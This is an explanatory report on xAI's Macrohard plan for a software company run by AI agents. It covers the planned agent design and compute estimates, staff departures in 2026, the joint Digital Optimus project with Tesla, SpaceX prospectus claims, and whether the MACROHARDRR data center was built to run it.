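Macrohard is Musk's plan for a software company run by AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own. He announced it in August 2025, four months before xAI bought the Southaven warehouse. By March 2026 most of the project's engineers had reportedly left or changed teams, and Musk had turned it into a joint project with Tesla. MACROHARDRR shares the project's name, but there is no good evidence that its computers were meant to run the project.

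### A joke about Microsoft

The name "Macrohard" is a joke about Microsoft that replaces "micro" and "soft" with their opposites. Musk tweeted "Macrohard >> Microsoft" in 2021, according to The Daily Star's *Musk launches new company called ‘Macrohard’*. On July 14, 2025, he described the project as "a macro challenge and a hard problem with stiff competition" and asked readers to guess its name, as Fanatical Futurist (2025) recounts. In March 2026 he called the name "a funny reference to Microsoft," according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

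The building names continue the joke. MACROHARDRR is evidently a spelling of "Macroharder," since Musk uses both names for the same building, and Minihard replaces "macro" with "mini." These readings are inferences from the words, not Musk's explanations. Taken literally, "Macrohard" describes a data center better than it describes the project, which is supposed to produce only software.

xAI applied for a US trademark on "Macrohard" on August 1, 2025. The application covers chatbots and software that produces human speech and text, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Takes On Bill Gates' Microsoft With 'Macrohard'. What It Is*. Grok would fit those categories too, so the application reveals little about the planned product. Three weeks later Musk invited people to join the project, writing that the name was "tongue-in-cheek" but the project "very real."

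### How AI agents would run a software company

Musk argued in the August post that companies like Microsoft don't manufacture hardware themselves, so "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI" (Quartz's *Elon Musk said he’s launching yet another company*). The premise is roughly right, since contractors make Microsoft's Xbox consoles and most of its employees work at a computer. But it doesn't easily follow that AI could simulate the whole company, because Microsoft also runs data centers, negotiates with large customers and answers for security flaws. Customers may want a person to be responsible for this work even if an AI could do it.

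His July post gave more detail about the design. The system would work roughly like this:

1. Grok starts hundreds of agents that specialize in coding or in creating and interpreting images and video.
2. The agents build a program together.
3. Other agents act as its users. Each works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, where it looks at the screen, clicks and types.
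4. The agents fix whatever went wrong and test the program again, until the result is "excellent."

The third step goes beyond the usual automated tests, which can confirm that a program calculates a tax bill correctly but may not reveal that nobody can find the button to print it. A simulated user could reveal that problem. Virtual machines also make testing safer, because the system can replace a damaged one with a clean copy.

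Deciding when a program is excellent would be harder. An agent can easily detect a crash, but it can't easily tell whether accountants would pay for the program. If the agents that test it use the same model as the agents that wrote it, they may miss the same problems.

### How much computing it would need

Agents like these need a lot of inference because they reinterpret the screen after nearly every action. Suppose 300 agents work around the clock, each acting once every five seconds. For each action, an agent reads a 1,500-token screenshot and writes 200 tokens. The model uses 150 billion parameters on each token, a tenth of the probable size of Grok 4.5, and performs two operations per parameter. Because inference is often inefficient, suppose also that each GB300 performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second, only 10 percent of its peak.

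- 300 agents ÷ 5 seconds = 60 actions per second
- 60 × 1,700 tokens = 102,000 tokens per second
- 102,000 × 2 × 150 billion = about 3 × 10^16 operations per second
- 3 × 10^16 ÷ (5 × 10^14) = about 60 GPUs

The agents would process almost 9 billion tokens a day, equivalent to about 9 million chatbot conversations of 1,000 tokens each, but they would fit in a single GB300 rack, which has 72 GPUs. MACROHARDRR is supposed to have about 3,060 racks, enough for roughly 3,000 such teams of agents. Even if each team needed ten times as much computing, the building could run 300 of them. SpaceXAI could therefore fill it only by running hundreds or thousands of simulated software companies, or by selling agents to a very large number of customers.

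### Departures in early 2026

When Musk reorganized the company in February 2026, Macrohard became one of its four teams, alongside Grok, coding and image generation, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews. Two of the project's leaders left that month. Toby Pohlen, one of xAI's founders, took over and left after 16 days.

Business Insider reported in March that the project had stalled. Nearly two dozen engineers had left it or moved to other teams, and Musk had criticized its progress, according to Briefly's summary of the report, *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*. The company had also suspended a data project with 600 outside workers, according to heise online's *„Macrohard“*. These workers were probably producing examples of people using computers, which developers need because the internet has plenty of text but few detailed recordings of ordinary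 office work.

*Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also said the project was on "pause." But most of these details come from Business Insider's unnamed sources, so the articles that repeat them aren't independent confirmation. Musk did acknowledge wider problems that month, writing that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up."

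### The joint project with Tesla

On March 11, a few hours after Business Insider published its article, Musk announced that Macrohard was a joint project with Tesla. Tesla had been working on its own computer-using agent, Digital Optimus, named after the company's humanoid robot. Musk now used both names for the same project.

Musk divided the work between two AI systems, according to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026). Grok would be the "master conductor/navigator" and decide what to do. A Tesla system would carry it out, using the last five seconds of screen video and keyboard and mouse activity. Musk compared the systems to the two kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described, one fast and instinctive, the other slow and deliberate.

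Macrohard had previously learned from screenshots, one step at a time. Molla's *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI's Macrohard falters* explains that Tesla's agent processes information continuously, like the company's driving software. This lets an agent react to changes between screenshots but also produces far more data. At ten frames per second, five seconds of video contains 50 images. If each took 1,500 tokens, Grok would have to process 75,000 tokens before every click. A small model designed for video could do this with far less computation.

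Musk planned to run the Tesla system on the company's AI4 chip, which he priced at $650, and Grok on Nvidia servers. A GPU at Colossus 2 costs about $78,000, or 120 times as much, though that includes its share of the building, power and cooling, while the $650 covers only Tesla's chip. The difference still shows why Musk wanted to move routine work off the GPUs. With that work moved, the joint design would need less inference from the data centers around Memphis than the original one.

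Musk also claimed that "no other company can yet do this." Reuters noted that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could already do a range of computer tasks on its own. His claim could therefore be true only of the real-time design.

The announcement was awkward for Musk in court, where Tesla shareholders were suing him for founding xAI as a separate company and wanted him to give Tesla his stake in it. He had written in September 2024 that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI," but he was now describing a Tesla project that depended on Grok.

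### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX described Macrohard as being in "the very early stages" in its May 2026 prospectus, nine months after Musk had called the project "very real." SpaceX and Tesla had not settled the financial terms, who would own the intellectual property, or how long they would work together, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*.

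Electrek concludes that neither Macrohard nor Terafab, the planned chip factory, had binding terms. For Terafab, SpaceX disclosed a general framework agreement with Tesla and warned that Tesla could leave. Electrek quotes no comparable agreement for Macrohard, which may have been even less settled.

In the amended prospectus it filed in June, SpaceX still presented Macrohard as a major opportunity. It wrote that the platform would do everything from coding to management. It estimated the market for AI applications in businesses at $22.7 trillion, about 80 percent of the total market it claimed for all its products. SpaceX didn't say how much of the $22.7 trillion Macrohard might win.

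AI coding tools are the part of this work that companies already buy. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the market for them at $7.65 billion in 2025 and a projected $22.2 billion in 2030. The 2030 projection is about a thousandth of SpaceX's figure for business applications.

### Cursor and the project's status in late 2026

SpaceXAI concentrated on that smaller market after Macrohard stalled. It had hired two Cursor employees by mid-March, and by July the companies were ready to release a joint model intended to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026).

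At his first meeting with all of Cursor's staff, around the time SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, takes this from The Information, which cited five anonymous insiders. Musk was counting on Cursor to help him catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cursor is the SpaceXAI product closest to the original Macrohard. Its agents can write and test code, but human programmers decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. The agents that built practice environments for Grok 4.5 came closer to Musk's plan, but they too worked from engineers' specifications.

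Macrohard was not among the company's main products in late 2026. According to Basenor's *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus*, Musk had promised to launch Digital Optimus in about six months, around September, and parked Teslas with AI4 chips would be able to run it. It is unclear whether Tesla and SpaceXAI met that date, or how many people still work on the project.

### Does MACROHARDRR run Macrohard?

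The MACROHARDRR building is probably not mainly for running the Macrohard project. When Musk announced the building on December 30, 2025, he mentioned only "training compute." Tom's Hardware's *Musk to expand xAI's training capacity to a monstrous 2 gigawatts* called it an extension of the Macrohard project, but the post it quotes doesn't support that. The article also wrongly placed the building in Memphis, so the reporter probably knew little about it beyond what Musk had written.

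Musk seems to have named MACROHARDRR after the Memphis building with "Macrohard" on its roof, since he posted "MACROHARDER coming soon" in reply to a picture of that roof. The names of later sites don't describe their computing work either. Spam, for example, refers to a canned-meat plant. SpaceX's prospectus defines Macrohard as a software platform and Colossus II as a group of data centers, and neither definition mentions the other term.

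The timing also makes a close connection unlikely. Molla writes that some of Macrohard's computing resources were reportedly moving to Tesla's Autopilot team in March 2026. Macrohard's computers were probably not in MACROHARDRR at that point, since local reporting still listed it as under construction six months later. By the time the building could provide much computing power, Macrohard had lost most of its original engineers.

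Musk's plan to equip MACROHARDRR for training is weaker evidence. A finished Macrohard would mostly need inference, which SpaceXAI could run more cheaply on Spam's simpler network. But the same GPUs can do both training and inference, and Macrohard's agents would probably first need reinforcement learning on computer tasks. MACROHARDRR would suit that training, even if the finished agents ran elsewhere.

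The other computers in the building could be a better clue to whether it serves Macrohard. Virtual machines run mainly on CPUs, and most Windows office software is written for the x86 processors found in ordinary PCs. The CPUs in a GB300 rack use a different design, Arm, so a company simulating thousands of office workers would probably want many x86 servers near its GPUs. The published plans for MACROHARDRR give only the number of GPUs, so outsiders can't check for these servers. Even many x86 servers wouldn't prove that the building served Macrohard, because SpaceXAI could also use them to train Grok or Cursor's coding agents.

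The building could still help Macrohard indirectly. In the joint design with Tesla, Grok directs the agents, so a better Grok trained at MACROHARDRR would improve Macrohard, as it would any other product that uses Grok.
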